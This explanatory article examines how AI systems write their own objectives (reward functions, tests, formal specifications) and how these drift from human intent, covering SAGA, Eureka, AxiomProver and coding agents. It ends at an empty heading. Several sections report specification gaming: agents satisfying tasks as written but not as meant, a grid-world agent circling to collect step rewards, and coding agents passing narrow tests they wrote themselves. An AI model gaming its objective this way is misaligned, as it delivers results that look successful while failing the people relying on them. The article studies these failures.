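# Checking an AI's self-written objectives against human intent

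## What is being checked, and against what?

People usually describe a task to an AI system in ordinary language, but the system often needs something stricter, such as a score to maximise, a set of tests to pass, or a logical statement to prove. Engineers used to write these criteria by hand. AI systems now increasingly write them from the plain request, then search for whatever satisfies them. It is an old problem in software engineering whether people can tell if such a criterion expresses what they meant. It is now also a problem in AI safety, because a capable system will pursue a wrong criterion as hard as a right one.

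The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. The principal's *intent* is what they want from the task, including conditions they never mention. An *objective* is an explicit criterion for scoring or accepting outcomes. Engineers call it a *specification* when it consists of conditions that a program or result must meet. The *formulator* writes the objective, and the *optimiser* searches for outcomes that do well on it. One AI system can now be both formulator and optimiser.

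### From intent to result

A principal's intent becomes a request, the request becomes a formal objective, and the objective becomes a result. Part of the intent can be lost at each step.

People leave things out of their requests, sometimes because they do not know them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an AI agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request is sensible, but the logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary, though an agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project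 itself. Liu and colleagues also built 64 tasks with such gaps, and the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the prompt as a lossy projection of intent, and the losses it lists include alternatives that the user had already rejected without recording why.

The second link is *formalisation*, the step that turns an informal goal into something a machine can evaluate. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) sorts the mismatches by source. Whoever writes the formal version may omit a constraint or include two that conflict, write for conditions that differ from those in which the system will run, or pick a measure that tracks the goal badly. The last problem arises in driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*,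 note that nobody knows how to fully write "drive safely and comfortably" as a mathematical function. Developers can instead use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about, such as how closely the car imitates human drivers. But many human drivers roll slowly through stop signs, so a car that scores well on this proxy may do the same.

At the third link, the optimiser pursues the objective. Its result may fail the objective, in which case a check will catch it. The harder case is a result that satisfies the objective in a way the principal did not intend, which researchers call *specification gaming*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of it and concludes that agents with a fixed objective often satisfy the task as defined but not as intended. It advises developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. The system need not be deceptive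 for this to happen. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough.

Errors in one step also carry over to the next. An agent could write excellent tests for "retries the payment after a timeout" that fully match the user's request but still pass code that charges the customer twice. A faithful objective therefore has to match the user's intent, and the request is only evidence of that intent.

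### One request, two conditions

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a simple request, to remove duplicates from a list of integers, can be read in two ways. Given the list [1,2,3,2,4], one user might want to keep a single copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4]. Another might want to remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4].

Each reading becomes a different condition. For the user who wants single copies, a formulator could require that the result contain every number in the input, no other numbers, and no number twice. For the user who wants repeated numbers gone, Lahiri gives a condition that amounts to requiring that a number appear in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input.

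Lahiri reports that a typical language model answers the request with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. The line makes the numbers into the keys of a dictionary and reads the keys back as a list. A dictionary cannot hold the same key twice, every input number becomes a key, and nothing else does. This argument proves, for every possible list, that the code meets the single-copy condition. If the user wanted [1,3,4], the program is wrong even though the proof is valid, because the fault is in the condition. This is a *formalisation error*, a difference in meaning between an objective and the intent that it should express.

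| Result for [1,2,3,2,4] | Single-copy condition | Repeated-numbers-gone condition |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4] | accepts | rejects |
| [4,3,2,1] | accepts | rejects |
| [1,3,4] | rejects | accepts |
| [4,3,1] | rejects | accepts |
| [1,1,3,4] | rejects | accepts |

The bottom rows show a gap in the repeated-numbers-gone condition, which Lahiri offers as the one that settles what the user meant. The condition does separate the two readings, but it also accepts [4,3,1], which is out of order, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. Some users will not mind the order, but hardly anyone who asked for duplicates to be removed would be content with [1,1,3,4]. If a two-line condition in an article about this problem has such a gap, longer ones written by machines deserve some suspicion.

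A poorly chosen test would also hide the difference between the two readings. Both give [1,2,3] on the list [1,2,3], so a user who checked only that case couldn't tell which condition they had been given.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long called the two checks involved *verification* and *validation*. Verification checks that a result satisfies the objective, and validation checks that the objective expresses the intent. NASA's systems engineering handbook makes much the same distinction. In the handbook, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it does what customers and other stakeholders expect of it in the setting where they will use it. The handbook says engineers can validate a product in each phase of its development, and it stresses the early phases, when a change of direction may still be affordable.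 In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased validation as the question "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

Even a verifier that never errs checks only whether a result satisfies an objective. It does not take the user's intent as an input. Suppose two users type "remove duplicates" and receive the same condition, code and proof, but one wanted [1,2,3,4] and the other wanted [1,3,4]. The verifier will give both the same verdict, so the verdict cannot show which user has the right program. A faster or more rigorous verifier would have the same limitation.

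De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, made a version of this objection against the whole project of proving programs correct. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal. They also predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program, which turned out to be wrong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists a verified operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. But the objection about the informal step still holds, because advances in proving programs correct don't remove that step.

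Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann expects AI to eliminate most of this work, after which the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He considers this progress because writing a specification takes far less work than writing a proof, and he thinks the risk of losing something in translation between plain and formal language is manageable. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more concerned. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, they argue that if a fallible model writes the specification, formal checking only shifts the trust problem from the code to the specification.

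There is evidence that the problem is real, but not yet of how large it is in ordinary use. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models requirements and incorrect programs, and asked for specifications. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both syntactically correct and consistent with the requirements. Many specifications failed verification on the incorrect program, as a faithful one should. Less often, the model wrote a specification that the incorrect program satisfied, so verification succeeded. These cases are the worrying ones because the user sees only a successful proof.

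Mathematics comes closest to escaping the difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the criterion and the desired outcome coincide, because a valid proof is what everyone wanted. But if a machine wrote the formal statement from an informal one, the checker guarantees only a proof of what the machine wrote, which may not be the intended theorem. This makes formal mathematics and verified software good places to study formalisation errors. The checker establishes that the result meets the formal objective, so researchers can look at the objective alone and count its mistakes. They cannot isolate the objective in this way for requests such as "drive comfortably".

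### The user as the only oracle

Software testers call a source of right answers an *oracle*. A specification can serve as the oracle for a program. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for the specification itself, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

Dai and colleagues put the same point in terms of sets. Let *I* be the set of input and output pairs that the user intends, and *S* the set that the specification accepts. The specification is correct when *S* = *I*. It is too loose if *S* contains pairs outside *I*, and too strict if *S* leaves out pairs in *I*. (Dai and colleagues call a specification "sound" when it is not too loose, but Lahiri calls it "sound" when it is not too strict.) For a user who wanted [1,3,4], the single-copy condition is both too loose and too strict, because it accepts [1,2,3,4] and rejects [1,3,4]. A program called a solver can often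 establish that two formal specifications accept the same set, but no program can compare *S* with *I* directly, because only the user knows *I*.

Every automatic check on a specification therefore compares it with a stand-in for the intent, such as a set of example cases or a second model's reading of the request. Lahiri recommends using such stand-ins and asking the user a few well-chosen questions, and the stand-ins may work well. But a person or model has to interpret the intent to produce the stand-in, and the check does not detect a misreading at that step.

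The payment case complicates the idea of the user as oracle. That user could not have listed "charge each order only once" as a requirement, because they didn't know that timed-out payments go through, but they would immediately reject a double charge. Users can often judge outcomes they could never have specified, so they keep the final say even though they are a poor source of specifications. *Specification Engineering*, the report of a 2025 seminar by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, accommodates both points by describing validation as securing a match between a formal model and either the real world or the stakeholders' mental models. According to the report, researchers still understand little about what makes a specification correct. The problem is harder still when principals have no settled intent to consult.

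### The purpose put into the machine

The worry goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interfere with had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory, run for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it.

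In Wiener's factory, a person chose the objective "maximum productivity". Today a system such as SAGA, from *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), can take a sentence asking for a potent, safe and synthesizable antibiotic, write its own scoring functions, and optimise candidates against them. The principal then has an objective that they did not draft. Someone who writes a scoring function by hand encounters choices such as how much potency to give up for safety, but a principal who receives a finished one has to find those choices in the code, and may not look for them.

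The checks also lose some independence. De Millo and colleagues argued that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. Chechik and colleagues report a similar concern about bias when one model generates both. A model that misreads "remove duplicates" may well base both the specification and the code on the same misreading, and the proof will then succeed because the two agree.

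Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the objective is faithful to the intent, whether a person can tell, and whether the system pursues the objective it wrote. The answers can differ. A thousand-line scoring function might be exactly right even though nobody can confirm it. A user might also read a short condition, see correctly that it expresses what they wanted, and still get work from a system that was optimising for something else.

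## How do AI systems write their own objectives?

Most systems that write their own objectives work in a cycle. In many of them, a model revises the objective after the first search, based on the results, and the search starts again. A person could review the objective at several points, but few systems require it.

### SAGA's two loops

SAGA, the scientific design system mentioned above, runs one loop inside another. The inner loop searches for good candidates, such as molecules, while the objectives stay fixed. The outer loop changes the objectives. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, each pass of the outer loop has four steps:

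1. The *planner*, a language model, reads the user's goal and the latest analysis, then proposes objectives. Each has a plain-language description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and sometimes a weight.
2. The *implementer* turns each description into a scoring function. If no existing function fits, a coding agent looks up methods on the web, writes Python code and tests it on sample candidates. If it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to revise the plan.
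3. The *optimizer* runs the inner loop. For antibiotics, a language model combines and alters existing molecules, the scoring functions rate the results, and the best molecules enter the next generation.
4. The *analyzer* studies the scores and the candidates, reports problems, and decides whether to stop.

SAGA has three modes, which differ in how much of this process people review. In *co-pilot* mode, scientists review the planner's proposals and the analyzer's reports. In *semi-pilot* mode, they comment only on the reports, and in *autopilot* mode, all four steps run without them. No mode includes a scheduled review of the scoring code. Even in co-pilot mode, scientists approve a description and the implementer then works alone. Scientists can supply scoring functions they already trust, and SAGA saves all its code, so someone could read it after the run.

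Scientists can also learn about an objective from the candidates it produces. During one co-pilot run, a scientist inspected the top ten molecules after the first round and noticed some would be hard to make. The objectives already included ease of synthesis, which SAGA measured by similarity to a compound for sale. The scientist asked for a second synthesis score, and the implementer added it.

### The metabolic stability score

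The goal for the antibiotic runs was to find new small molecules that were highly effective, safe and "drug-like", meaning that their general properties resemble those of existing drugs. Neither the goal nor the background notes mentioned how quickly the body would break the molecules down.

In an autopilot run, the first round raised the average predicted antibacterial activity from 0.0008 to 0.1051 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drug-likeness fell, and the more active molecules tended to be less drug-like. The analyzer also found that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, both of which the body can break down quickly. The planner therefore proposed an objective for metabolic stability, and the implementer wrote this score:

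*S* = max(0, 1 − 0.15*a* − 0.12*m* − 0.18*p* − 0.10*c*)

Here *a* counts primary amines, *m* morpholine rings, *p* exposed phenols, and *c* aliphatic aldehydes and ketones. A molecule with one primary amine and one morpholine ring scores 0.73. Experts later confirmed that the new objective was correct, but in autopilot mode nobody had to approve it before the optimizer used it.

The antibiotic set-up multiplies the separate scores, so one primary amine lowers an otherwise clean molecule's total by 15%. The optimizer will still rank the version with the amine higher if the amine raises the product of the other scores by more than about 18%, a threshold that no person chose.

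The code also penalises more than the description covers. To find aldehydes and ketones, it looks for a carbon that is double-bonded to an oxygen and attached to a saturated carbon. Many amides and esters fit this pattern too. Paracetamol and aspirin would each lose 0.10, although neither contains an aldehyde or ketone. This may matter little in practice, but a reader who checked only the description would miss it.

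It is also unclear how much the score helped. SAGA's developers say that it and a new drug-likeness score moved the molecules towards a better range. But in their supplementary analysis, objectives added after the first round did not obviously raise the share of molecules that passed their computational checks. Their laboratory tests did not measure metabolic stability.

### SAGA against fixed objectives, and in the laboratory

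To test whether revising the objectives helps, SAGA's developers also ran the optimizer alone, with the starting objectives fixed. This version raised predicted activity at the expense of drug-likeness, while the full system balanced the two in all three modes. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because drug-likeness was part of the written goal but not of the starting scoring functions, so the fixed version was not optimizing for it. Still, the full system recovered a part of the goal that its first objectives had left out.

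Something similar happened when the developers applied SAGA to chemical engineering. A system rewarded only for product purity added equipment that didn't improve it, because the reward included no penalty for extra equipment. SAGA added objectives for cost and material flow, which led to simpler designs.

Human involvement made little difference to the antibiotic scores, apparently because all three modes produced similar objectives. In the chemical task, some results varied more when people intervened less.

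In the laboratory, chemists synthesised 28 molecules and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four inhibited its growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a compound that makes its outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed little toxicity to two human cell lines at the dose it needed to stop the bacteria. That molecule is unlike any known antibiotic, but its potency and its ability to enter bacteria still need to improve.

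These are reasonable early results for drug discovery but weak evidence about self-written objectives. The chemists looked for close relatives of SAGA's designs that suppliers could provide, rather than making the exact designs, and experts picked from those relatives by hand. Some designs came from co-pilot runs and others from a mixture of the three modes. Nobody tested molecules from the fixed version for comparison.

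A second experiment comes closer to testing an objective itself. SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to a protein involved in cancer. The researchers tested 24, and three attached. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (*p* = 0.03), which no single standard measure did. With only three successes, the result is encouraging but far from settled.

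### Eureka and the trouble with resemblance

Researchers had used a similar cycle for robots two years earlier. Robots often learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The objective is the *reward function*, which assigns the reward. Good reward functions are hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

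Eureka uses a language model to write the objective. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a robot simulator. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a simulated robot on each. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a record of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote a new batch. The cycle ran for five rounds.

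Eureka searches for reward code *R* that maximises *F*(*A*(*R*)), where *A*(*R*) is the behaviour that training on *R* produces and *F* measures success at the task. People supplied *F*, which for the two-handed manipulation tasks just recorded success or failure. So GPT-4 wrote the reward code that the robot learned from, but Eureka used the human-written *F* to select the best version. The cycle had no step at which a person read the reward code.

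On 24 of 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the experts who designed the tasks. The average improvement was 52% on a scale normalised to the human rewards. Where Ma and colleagues compared the reward functions, most of Eureka's better rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, although Eureka's reward worked much better.

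Comparing a machine-written objective with one's own does not by itself show whether the machine's is good. Suppose a robot hand has to turn a cup. One reward might score how close the fingers stay to the cup, and another the cup's angle and the smoothness of the movement. The two would give different scores at many moments in training, yet both might train the hand to turn the cup. A weak correlation between the human's reward and the machine's can therefore mean that the machine's is better or that it is wrong, and a strong one might mean that the machine's repeats the human's mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires an independent measure of success, such as the *F* that Ma and colleagues had.

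Resemblance to a human-written scoring function is a better check when both versions are supposed to implement the same description. SAGA's developers compared five of the implementer's scoring functions with human-written versions on randomly chosen molecules, and the scores agreed closely. This is good evidence that the implementer can code what the planner describes, but the comparison didn't test whether the planner described the right thing.

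Ma and colleagues acknowledge that *F* may also fail to match what people want. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Most of 20 users preferred the new gait to that of the original Eureka robot, though the new gait was somewhat slower.

### What later reward-writing systems added

Later systems differ in whether they keep a person in the cycle. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two systems related to Eureka, Text2Reward and REvolve, often need human feedback. Its own method divides a task into short subtasks so that each reward can be simpler. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, describe CARD, in which a language model judges whether the robot's behaviour matches the request, so revision can continue without a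 human judge. Su and colleagues welcome this, but suggest requiring human approval of reward changes where safety is critical.

An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, which makes it awkward to ask for subtasks in a particular order. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model write two rewards, one for which subtask to do next, given the last one, and one for how to carry it out. Unlike in Eureka, the measure of success is available only for the final evaluation, so the language model has to work from the user's description without it. This is closer to the position of a principal who can describe what they want but has no formula for it.

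In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model states a design idea and then writes the code for a reward. Errors and later edits can make the code differ from the stated idea, which could mislead anyone who reads only the explanation. Once the code runs, the model writes a new summary to match it. This summary is a better guide to what the reward does, though it could accurately describe the wrong reward.

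Early training results are not a dependable check either, and a person who relies on them could easily choose a poor reward. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained robot controller several times, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared the copies on a common measure of success. The rankings were unreliable while the controller was still weak, because it rarely reached situations where the differences between the rewards mattered.

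The approach also works less well in some fields. *medR* (2026) presents a system for designing rewards from clinical data and compares it with language models that write the reward code directly. The language models' rewards led to consistently worse results than the paper's own, more structured method. The policy learned from GPT-5's reward for treating sepsis scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence, a sign that it was using inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

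### A prover that writes its own theorem

In mathematics, the objective can be a formal statement that the system must prove. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave an open problem to AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math. They supplied three files. The first set out the conjecture and its definitions in ordinary mathematical prose, the second named the version of Lean to use (a programming language in which a computer can check proofs), and the third contained only the instruction "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean."

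AxiomProver wrote a formal version of Fel's conjecture in one file and a complete proof in another. Lean confirmed the proof, but people still had to check whether the formal version matched the original conjecture. They could see the formal version only after AxiomProver had proved it.

A small case shows some of what they would have to check. The conjecture is about which whole numbers can be made by adding copies of a few chosen numbers. With 3 and 5, every whole number can be made except 1, 2, 4 and 7, which are called the gaps. The conjecture links the gaps to a series of algebraic quantities, *K*₀, *K*₁ and so on. In the simplest case, which Fel had already worked out, *K*₀ = *g* + (*s* − 1)/2, where *g* is the number of gaps and *s* is the sum of the chosen numbers. For 3 and 5 this gives 4 + 7/2 = 7.5, which matches a direct calculation. If a formal definition wrongly counted 0 as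 a gap, there would be five gaps instead of four, and a reader who tried this example would notice.

Chen and colleagues worked through three examples of this kind, using a script they wrote by hand and did not give to AxiomProver. They then wrote a conventional proof for human readers without AI, using the Lean version as a reference. The conventional proof is a stronger safeguard than Lean's check alone, because a mathematician can follow the published argument from Fel's definitions without trusting the machine-written formal statement.

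Even so, someone has to judge the definitions. The published proof defines one quantity through the coefficients of a polynomial rather than through syzygies, the algebraic objects in the paper's title. Chen and colleagues call this choice somewhat ad hoc but sufficient for the theorem, and a reader needs to know the subject to see that it is sufficient.

### Coding agents that write their own tests

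Coding agents do this on a smaller scale and much more often. An agent that receives a bug report may write a test that reproduces the bug, then change the program until the test passes, so the test becomes all or part of the agent's objective.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen and Peng, 2026) analysed 5,000 recorded runs in which six models tried to resolve real software issues. Most of the models commonly wrote tests, but the test files contained far more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a condition. An assertion is an explicit criterion that someone could read and dispute. When a test only prints a value, the agent has to decide whether the output looks right, and the test may never record that decision.

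An agent's test can also be too narrow. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo and Liu, 2026) found that a test that fails before a repair and passes after it may cover only one of the bug's symptoms. The agent then fixes part of the problem and passes its own test.

*REAgent* (2026) could measure such faults because its benchmarks included correct repairs. It counted a test meant to reproduce a bug as correct if the test failed on the original program and passed on the repaired one. A noticeable share of the tests were wrong, although even imperfect tests improved the agents' overall results. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no correct repair to compare with, since producing one is the agent's task.

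Larger systems give the writing and the checking to separate agents. Anthropic built one that produces whole applications without human intervention, in which one agent generates the work and another evaluates it. The developer first had to write criteria that let the evaluator grade matters of taste. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, an outside summary, describes a third agent that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The evaluator then uses the application as a customer would and tests it against a "sprint contract". A person thus sets some of the standards, but a model decides most of what the application should do.

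The table compares the main cases. The last column shows when a person would normally first see the objective, though in most cases they could look earlier.

| System | Form of the objective | Who writes it | Who optimises for it | When a person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA, co-pilot | Weighted scoring functions | Planner and scientists write descriptions; implementer writes code | Optimizer | Descriptions before each round; code only if they look |
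| SAGA, semi-pilot | Weighted scoring functions | Planner and implementer, after human comments | Optimizer | In reports after each round |
| SAGA, autopilot | Weighted scoring functions | Planner and implementer | Optimizer | After the run |
| Eureka | Reward code, selected by a human-supplied measure of success | GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning algorithm | After the search; the measure of success beforehand |
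| AxiomProver | Formal theorem statement in Lean | AxiomProver | AxiomProver | After the proof |
| Coding agents in benchmark runs | Tests and printed values | The agent | The same agent | In the record of the run |
| Anthropic's application builder | Product specification and grading criteria | Planning agent; developer writes the criteria | Generating agent | Criteria beforehand; specification only if they look |

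## What goes wrong when a goal is put into formal terms?

People and AI models make many of the same mistakes when they write reward functions, test suites and theorem statements. Most of the recorded mistakes come from formal mathematics and verified software. Reward functions and planning models have closely similar mistakes, plus a few of their own.

### Too weak, too strong or simply different

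*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small programming task that shows the basic errors. Given a sorted list of numbers and a number *k*, a program must return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from zero, or −1 if *k* is not in the list. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and *k* = 20, the right answer is 1.

A specification for this program has a *postcondition*, which describes the correct outputs. If it requires only that the returned position hold *k*, it is too weak because it leaves out "leftmost", an error called an *omitted condition*. Position 3 then satisfies the postcondition, so a faulty program can pass. If the postcondition doesn't allow −1, it is too strong, because no answer can satisfy it when *k* is absent.

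The specification also has a *precondition*, which describes the inputs that the program must handle. Here the effects are reversed, so an added condition makes the task easier and a missing one makes it harder. One faulty precondition in the example assumes that each number in the list is strictly larger than the one before. Under this *added assumption*, each number can occur only once, so any position that holds *k* is the leftmost. An ordinary binary search, which starts in the middle and returns the first match it finds, would pass verification. But when it searches for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it returns position 2 instead of 1. Another faulty precondition leaves out the requirement that the list be sorted. A correct binary search then fails verification because it can't handle unsorted lists, although it does everything the user asked.

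An omission can therefore make the objective weaker or stronger than intended. The objective becomes weaker if the formulator leaves out a requirement on the result, and stronger if they leave out an assumption about the inputs, just as a theorem is stronger when it reaches the same conclusion from fewer assumptions.

A formal statement that omits a condition makes a stronger claim, but that claim may still be true, and even experts can misjudge this. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) discuss a textbook exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space. The task is to find a subspace that the map sends onto its full range and that shares only zero with the map's null space (the vectors that the map sends to zero). The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. But the theorem holds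 without that condition, because every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, and any complement of the null space meets both requirements. A proof of the Lean statement therefore also solves the textbook exercise.

Some objectives differ from the intent without being weaker or stronger than it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should remove the first element of a list. Its specification instead requires the program to return everything except the last element. Given [1, 2, 3], the user wants [2, 3], but the specification requires [1, 2].

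### Wrong types, dropped parts and empty conditions

The natural numbers in Lean start at zero, so subtraction stops there and 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean also sets 2/0 to 0. These conventions conveniently give every expression a value, but they can change what a statement means. Suppose a formal goal requires a warehouse's stock minus its orders to be at least zero, with both declared as natural numbers. With a stock of 2 and orders for 3, the difference is 0 and the condition holds, as it would for orders of any size. The wrong type can also make a true statement false. Subtracting 3 from 2 and then adding 3 should give 2, but with natural numbers it gives 3.

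A formulator can also *drop part of the request*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, so a system can complete the formal task without finding the equality cases.

A *vacuous specification* is an extreme case. Amster and colleagues describe a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

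A formal statement is also vacuous if nothing can meet its assumptions. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the collection of the same name, in which Google DeepMind and outside contributors state open and solved problems in Lean. An early definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been true by default. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

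### Rewards and optimisation models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward functions that a language model, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for simulated agents in grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment rewards the agent only for reaching the goal, which an untrained agent seldom does, so the language model had to add rewards for progress along the way.

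One of its reward functions gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, but movement was a bad proxy for progress. If reaching the goal is worth one point, fifty steps of circling earn as much. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of attempts.

A standard way to avoid this is to choose a function Φ that scores each situation, for instance by closeness to the goal, and give the agent a reward of *F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) when it moves from situation *s* to *s*′. The factor γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the agent loses by retreating exactly what it gained by approaching, so returning to its starting point gives it no net reward. Adding rewards of this form does not change which behaviour is best. Wang and colleagues did not require the language model to use this form.

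Other failures resembled those in mathematics. The environment represents actions such as "turn left" and "pick up" by numbers, and the language model sometimes mixed up the numbers, an error similar to picking the wrong type in Lean. When Wang and colleagues described the interface in full, the model stopped using invalid action numbers and undocumented data fields. In rarer cases, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

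The same request also produced objectives of very different quality. On the larger key-and-door task, success averaged 58% with the model's first reward function, against 2% with no added reward. But the choice of reward function explained an estimated 96% of the variation between runs (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). In a world where the agent must avoid lava, the model's rewards lowered success from 64% to 38%.

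The same range of errors occurs in planning problems. An *optimisation model* has quantities to choose, constraints to respect, and a total to minimise or maximise. Suppose a charity has to take 50 people to an event. A minibus seats 12 and costs £90, and a taxi seats 4 and costs £35. With *m* minibuses and *t* taxis, the model should minimise 90*m* + 35*t*, subject to 12*m* + 4*t* ≥ 50, where *m* and *t* are whole numbers. The best plan is four minibuses and one taxi, for £395.

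If the formulator writes ≤ in place of ≥, the best plan is to send no vehicles, for £0, which is the same failure as the empty list. If they forget to require whole numbers, the answer is 4.17 minibuses. Anyone would notice either mistake. But suppose the charity can hire only three minibuses and the formulator leaves out that limit. The model's best plan is still four minibuses and a taxi, which looks sensible and costs £15 less than the best plan the charity could carry out.

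*Wrong weights* can be even harder to notice. Suppose the charity would also like people to travel by taxi, for comfort, if it can afford to. The formulator represents this by subtracting an amount from the total for each person in a taxi, but has to choose the amount because the charity never gave one. At £1 per person, the best plan is still four minibuses and one taxi. At £2, it is thirteen taxis and no minibuses.

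Weights have no counterpart in an ordinary theorem statement, because a proof either establishes the statement or doesn't. Replacing one mathematical definition with another resembles using a proxy, but mathematicians can prove that two definitions agree. For example, one version of the ProofNet benchmark spells out the definition of a "perfect set" and a later version uses the Lean library's own definition, and a proof can connect the two. Nobody can prove that forward steps amount to progress, or that a taxi ride is worth an extra £2, because the answers depend on the world or on what the principal prefers. A proxy that works for ordinary outcomes may also fail once an optimiser searches for unusual ones. Bonuses that are too small have no counterpart either. A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still be useless if the agent can't learn from it, whereas a theorem statement doesn't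 have to help anyone find its proof.

### Which errors reveal themselves?

Some errors come to light as soon as someone tries to meet the objective, and others never do.

| Error | Usual effect | What happens when someone tries to meet the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition on the result | Too weak | A wrong result passes, often with no sign of trouble |
| Omitted assumption about the inputs | Too strong, sometimes harmlessly | Attempts fail, or someone finds a counterexample |
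| Wrong domain or type | Any | An absurd answer or counterexample may appear; a condition that is always true stays hidden |
| Dropped part of the request | Too weak | The result passes, and only a comparison with the request exposes the gap |
| Vacuous specification | Too weak | Success comes suspiciously easily |
| Added assumption | Too weak | The result passes, then may fail in use |
| Proxy in place of the real quantity | Different | The score is high, and only a separate measure of success shows the problem |
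| Wrong weights | Different | The result usually looks reasonable |

An objective that is too strong can be hard to detect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 benchmark problems with flaws that made them unprovable, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The provers failed on most of the problems whether or not the statement was flawed, so a person who saw only the failures could not have told an impossible problem from a hard one.

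A disproof is much more informative. Firsching and colleagues regularly run AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, on their collection to look for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements.

A weak objective comes to light when someone notices that success was surprisingly easy. If a statement is only slightly too weak, its proof may look normal. When people repaired a number of weakened statements in ProofNet, the provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested scored lower, because they had been getting credit for easier problems than the ones in the textbooks. Impossible problems lower a prover's score and weakened ones raise it, so a benchmark can contain many of both and still produce a believable total.

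The best sign that a reward is badly specified is a high score combined with failure at the task. Wang and colleagues built an automatic warning triggered by this combination, which requires a separate record of whether the task succeeded. They tried it on simulated runners, but the task has no finish line, so the software recorded every run as a failure. The warning went off every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

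### Erdős problem 124

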